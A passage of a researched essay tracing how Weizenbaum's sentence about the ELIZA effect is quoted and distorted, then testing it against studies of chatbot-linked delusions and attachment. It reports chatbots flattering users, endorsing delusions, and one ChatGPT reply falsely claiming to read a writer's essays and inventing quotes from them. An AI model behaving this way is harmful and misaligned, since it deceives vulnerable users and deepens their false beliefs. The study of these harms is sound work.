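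### Wordings and signs of copying

Most writers quote the sentence in full, beginning with "What I had not realized is that". Others make small changes, some of which alter its meaning.

| Wording | Where it appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "I had not realized ... that" | Wikipedia; Nazzal | Drops "What" and "is" and leaves the claim intact |
| Begins at "extremely short exposures", with "can" for "could" | The title of the post by Besse | Removes Weizenbaum's surprise and turns a remark about the past into a general rule |
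| "otherwise normal people" for "quite normal people" | Bergstrom and West, in *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks* | Suggests that the delusion is the one abnormal thing about them |
| "relationships" for "relationship" in the line that follows | Smithsonian Magazine | Hardly any |

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West use their version in an online course on large language models, in a lesson about why fluent language leads people to overrate a program. Besse's title is a fair paraphrase because it puts "can" outside the quotation marks, and the post gives the original wording underneath.

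Two writers who print the full sentence may each have taken it from the book, so a shared alteration is better evidence of copying. Nazzal's epigraph has the same omission as Wikipedia's version, marked with the same dots, and probably came from there directly or through another website. Timing can also suggest copying. Coherenceism News (2026) printed the full sentence on 9 March, the day after Willison's post, but by then its author could have found it in dozens of places. Academics also quote the sentence. The publisher's abstract for Apprich's *Talking Machines* chapter consists only of it, perhaps because the chapter opens with it.

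### Recurring distortions

Several writers place the sentence in the 1960s. Coherenceism News correctly says that Weizenbaum wrote it in 1976, but then calls it "sixty years old", which in March 2026 would mean 1966. Junkee gives no date for it but presents it as Weizenbaum's comment on an episode in 1964, and Berry's essay dates it to 1967. An early date makes Weizenbaum's retrospective judgment look like an observation he made at the time.

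Others treat the sentence as a prediction. According to IEEE Spectrum, Weizenbaum believed that humanity would collectively suffer from this delusional thinking "in the digital age". Jarry's "warning" is a milder example of this reading. However, the sentence describes something that had already happened. A writer who wants an early warning could instead quote the 1966 paper, where, as Tarnoff points out, Weizenbaum worried that people might credit computers with judgment "deserving of credibility" and added, "A certain danger lurks there."

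IEEE Spectrum also states that Weizenbaum "called this the Eliza effect", though the name probably came from other researchers. Korducki avoids this mistake by writing that the phenomenon "became known as" the ELIZA effect, but still equates the effect with delusional thinking.

The most common distortion is leaving out the two preceding sentences, which draw a comparison to cars, instruments and programmers' computers. Almost everyone omits them. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the line after the sentence but not the two before it. Of these writers, only Besse quotes the whole passage.

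Retellings also get the surrounding story wrong. *The Eliza Effect*, an essay from June 2026, says the secretary lashed out at Weizenbaum when she discovered that he "audited the conversation logs", and quotes the sentence soon afterwards. In Weizenbaum's book, users in general protested, and he had only suggested reading their conversations.

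## How well the sentence describes users of today's chatbots

In a 2023 editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesized that LLM chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2025 journalists began reporting apparent cases, which came to be called "AI psychosis". Researchers have since studied chat logs, survey responses and hospital records, so they know far more about these users than Weizenbaum knew about ELIZA's. Some parts of his description fit these users better than others.

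### Minutes or months

The most detailed evidence on exposure comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Moore, Anthis and colleagues. They collected the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support group. They kept only logs with signs of delusion. After long discussions of physics, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies.

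The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to code by hand. After reading samples, the team defined 28 codes for things that users and chatbots do, such as treating the chatbot as a person. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match. The model found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages, and found the chatbot presenting itself as sentient in 21.2% of chatbot messages. The researchers also labelled 560 messages themselves. Their agreement with the model was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 280 messages drawn at random, the model found a match 49 times and the human majority only 25 times, so the published percentages are probably too high.

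These users' exposures were longer than the "extremely short" ones Weizenbaum described. Ten of the 19 logs contain more than 10,000 messages, and the largest contains 121,415. The eleven dated logs span from just under one year to almost three, including any ordinary use before the delusions began. The smallest log is a single conversation of 125 messages, which may be only part of what that user typed. Most conversations were short, with a median of 14 messages, but users kept coming back, and one conversation reached 5,067 messages.

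The rest of a conversation was also, on average, more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's romantic messages may have kept people typing, or people who would have had long conversations anyway may have been more likely to receive them.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in 185 reports that the Human Line Project had gathered from users and people close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Among the 64 reports that gave a duration, the median was 12 months of chatbot use. The two studies may share participants, since both drew on the same group, and neither compared its cases with heavy users who stayed well. The known delusions mostly involved long use, but these data can't show how much long use adds to the risk,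 since someone who is becoming delusional may also type more.

Even a short conversation with a chatbot can change what people believe. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version came away more certain that they had been right and less willing to make peace. This is probably the closest modern equivalent of what Weizenbaum described, since it involved ordinary people and a brief conversation, but the participants became self-righteous, which is well short of delusional.

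### What the program contributes

DOCTOR could only repeat the user's words back or print a stock phrase. An LLM chatbot composes each reply from patterns learned from a huge body of text, so it can bring in facts, theories and names that the user never typed. It can also make false claims about itself. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one piece "stunning" without having retrieved it. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it answered "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had not written. ELIZA's users had to imagine that the program understood them, whereas Guinzburg only had to believe ChatGPT's claim that it was reading her essays. She caught the error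 because she knew what she had written.

LLM chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, trace it to a stage of training in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model to favour highly rated ones. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not these are accurate. In one test with simulated users, every model reinforced delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered help or a warning in only about 40% of the turns that needed one.

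Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. But their definition includes restating what the user has just said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of messages and which is close to DOCTOR's whole method. Other parts of the definition describe things ELIZA did not do. In 37.5% of messages, for example, the chatbot gave the user's ideas grand significance. One chatbot told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

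Memory is another difference. ELIZA could bring back a remark from earlier in the conversation, whereas ChatGPT can draw on previous conversations. OpenAI introduced this feature in April 2025, the same month it acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o was too sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues note that most of the harms in their reports began between April and September of that year. The timing suggests that these changes may have contributed, but chatbot use was growing anyway, and the survey was likely to attract recent cases because it opened in August 2025.

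Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to try to separate the user's contribution to the delusions from the chatbot's. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this influence fades by a fixed proportion with every turn. They estimated four of these influences. The last column below shows the average for each, converted from log-odds into a multiple of the odds.

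| Influence | Turns until half of it has faded | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect, but after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest, because once it had endorsed a delusion it tended to keep doing so. The model fitted the logs clearly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

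These estimates rest on the order of messages, which doesn't prove cause. A user whose illness was getting worse for other reasons might also have produced more and more delusional messages, with the chatbot echoing them. Only an experiment could rule this out, and one that tried to make people delusional would be unethical.

People have also long had delusions about new technology that the technology did not cause. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a Vanderbilt University Medical Center study of the records of 215,712 mental health patients. The researchers linked chatbot use to psychosis in 28 patients, but another 28 had delusions about AI with no sign that they had used it.

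Still, projection alone is a poor explanation for logs in which the program endorses delusions more often than the user does. Some of these conversations began as role-play or fiction. Weizenbaum also told DOCTOR's users to play a role, but ELIZA couldn't add new events to their story or tell them it was true.

The same abilities allow an LLM chatbot to contradict a delusion, which DOCTOR could never do. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. However, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, an outside study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, found that all three versions of ChatGPT it tested often responded inappropriately to such prompts, although GPT-5 did better than the free product. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed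 long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. Nearly all of this evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

### Quite normal people

The Vanderbilt study is the best source on who becomes ill. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis the researchers linked to chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. Lee (2026) reports in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, that 17.6% of 17 patients with psychosis who used chatbots in an everyday way were in a first episode.

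The researchers concluded that in 64% of the 28 cases the chatbot had amplified symptoms that were already there, which suggests that most of these people were not quite normal before they used it, even though this was their first episode. According to Lee, it set off new symptoms in three people. A chatbot always offers answers, and Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

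The 28 patients are 0.013% of those in the records, but this percentage doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot because the records don't show how many of the 215,712 patients used one. As Lee points out, use goes unrecorded when nobody asks about it. The Vanderbilt team began its search after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, whereas John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of such patients and never saw one, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

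Of the reports from the Human Line Project, 32.4% mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9% a psychotic disorder. These figures are probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. Among people who reported their own experience, 54.7% mentioned a diagnosis and 8.4% a psychotic disorder. Most of this group therefore had no known history of psychosis, but about half had some history of mental illness.

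Individual cases are often hard to classify. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who had never had psychosis or mania and came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was taking prescription stimulants and had been short of sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists cases ranging from a person on the autism spectrum with no earlier psychiatric incidents to a 41-year-old man who had had drug-induced psychosis, was taking hormones and barely slept.

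The only estimates for a whole population of users come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The company reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages would represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

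OpenAI warns that small changes in method could alter such numbers a great deal. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would make up 0.05% of all users, which is most of the 0.07%. The estimates also don't establish cause. At any time a few people in every thousand have a psychotic disorder, and some of them will use ChatGPT, so the 0.07% could include many people whose illness has nothing to do with chatbots.

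The phrase "quite normal" is hard to defend, though the rarity of such cases doesn't refute the sentence. The phrase best fits the few people who showed no sign of illness before a chatbot seemed to set off their symptoms. Even for them, a doctor can rarely rule out an illness that was about to begin anyway.

### Attachment without a false belief

Attachment is much more common than psychosis and easier to study experimentally. Moore and colleagues cite nationally representative surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship. All 19 participants in their own study of delusions expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, so attachment and delusion can occur together, but most people who enjoy a chatbot's company are never included in such a study.

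In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions made little consistent difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to finish with worse results on all four measures, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Average use was about five minutes a day, far less than in the logs of delusional users.

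Later trials, with 3,532 participants in all, varied the chatbot's behaviour more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over a month of daily use, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. A month of conversation brought no measurable benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

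These results suggest that attachment takes time to build, whereas Weizenbaum was struck by how quickly it came. Participants also came to see the relationship-seeking versions more as a friend than as a tool, and their views on whether AI can be conscious shifted. Neither change is a clinical delusion, but people's feelings about a chatbot may gradually affect what they think it is.

### An old tendency or a new cause

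Some scholars see the same thing happening now as in the 1960s. Stone and Stojnić write that ChatGPT "seems designed to facilitate" the ELIZA effect. Suchman argues that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through large changes in technology. The psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson make a similar argument about mental illness in their 2025 commentary "AI psychosis is not a new threat", which draws lessons from delusions involving older media.

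Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a social media feed mostly influences its reader, whereas a chatbot and its user shape each other turn by turn, which can destabilise people in a way "that previous technologies could not achieve". They are comparing chatbots with social media, not with ELIZA, whose replies also depended on what the user typed. But ELIZA added nothing of its own, so it could not amplify a user's belief, and they have the better case that chatbots differ in this respect. The ELIZA effect explains why people find a program's replies meaningful, but understanding why a particular user becomes convinced of having invented faster-than-light travel requires reading the replies.

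Another worry is that people will apply the vocabulary of illness too widely. Au Yeung and colleagues set out reasons for and against making AI-associated psychosis a diagnosis. A recognised name could help doctors spot cases and put pressure on companies to act. But existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, a new one could bring stigma, and the popular label implies an unproven cause. The label may also be inaccurate, since most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis often includes. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions".

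Even that term can be too broad. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the survey's 102 delusional reports, appearing in 46%, and the form for relatives and friends asked about it directly. Yet in a 2026 YouGov poll that Au Yeung and colleagues cite, roughly 10% to 20% of US adults thought that AI systems were already conscious. Hardly any of those tens of millions of people are ill. Psychiatrists also consider how firmly someone holds a belief, how much distress it causes and how far it disrupts the person's life. A user who is fond of Claude and suspects that it is conscious may sleep well, go to work and change their mind next week.
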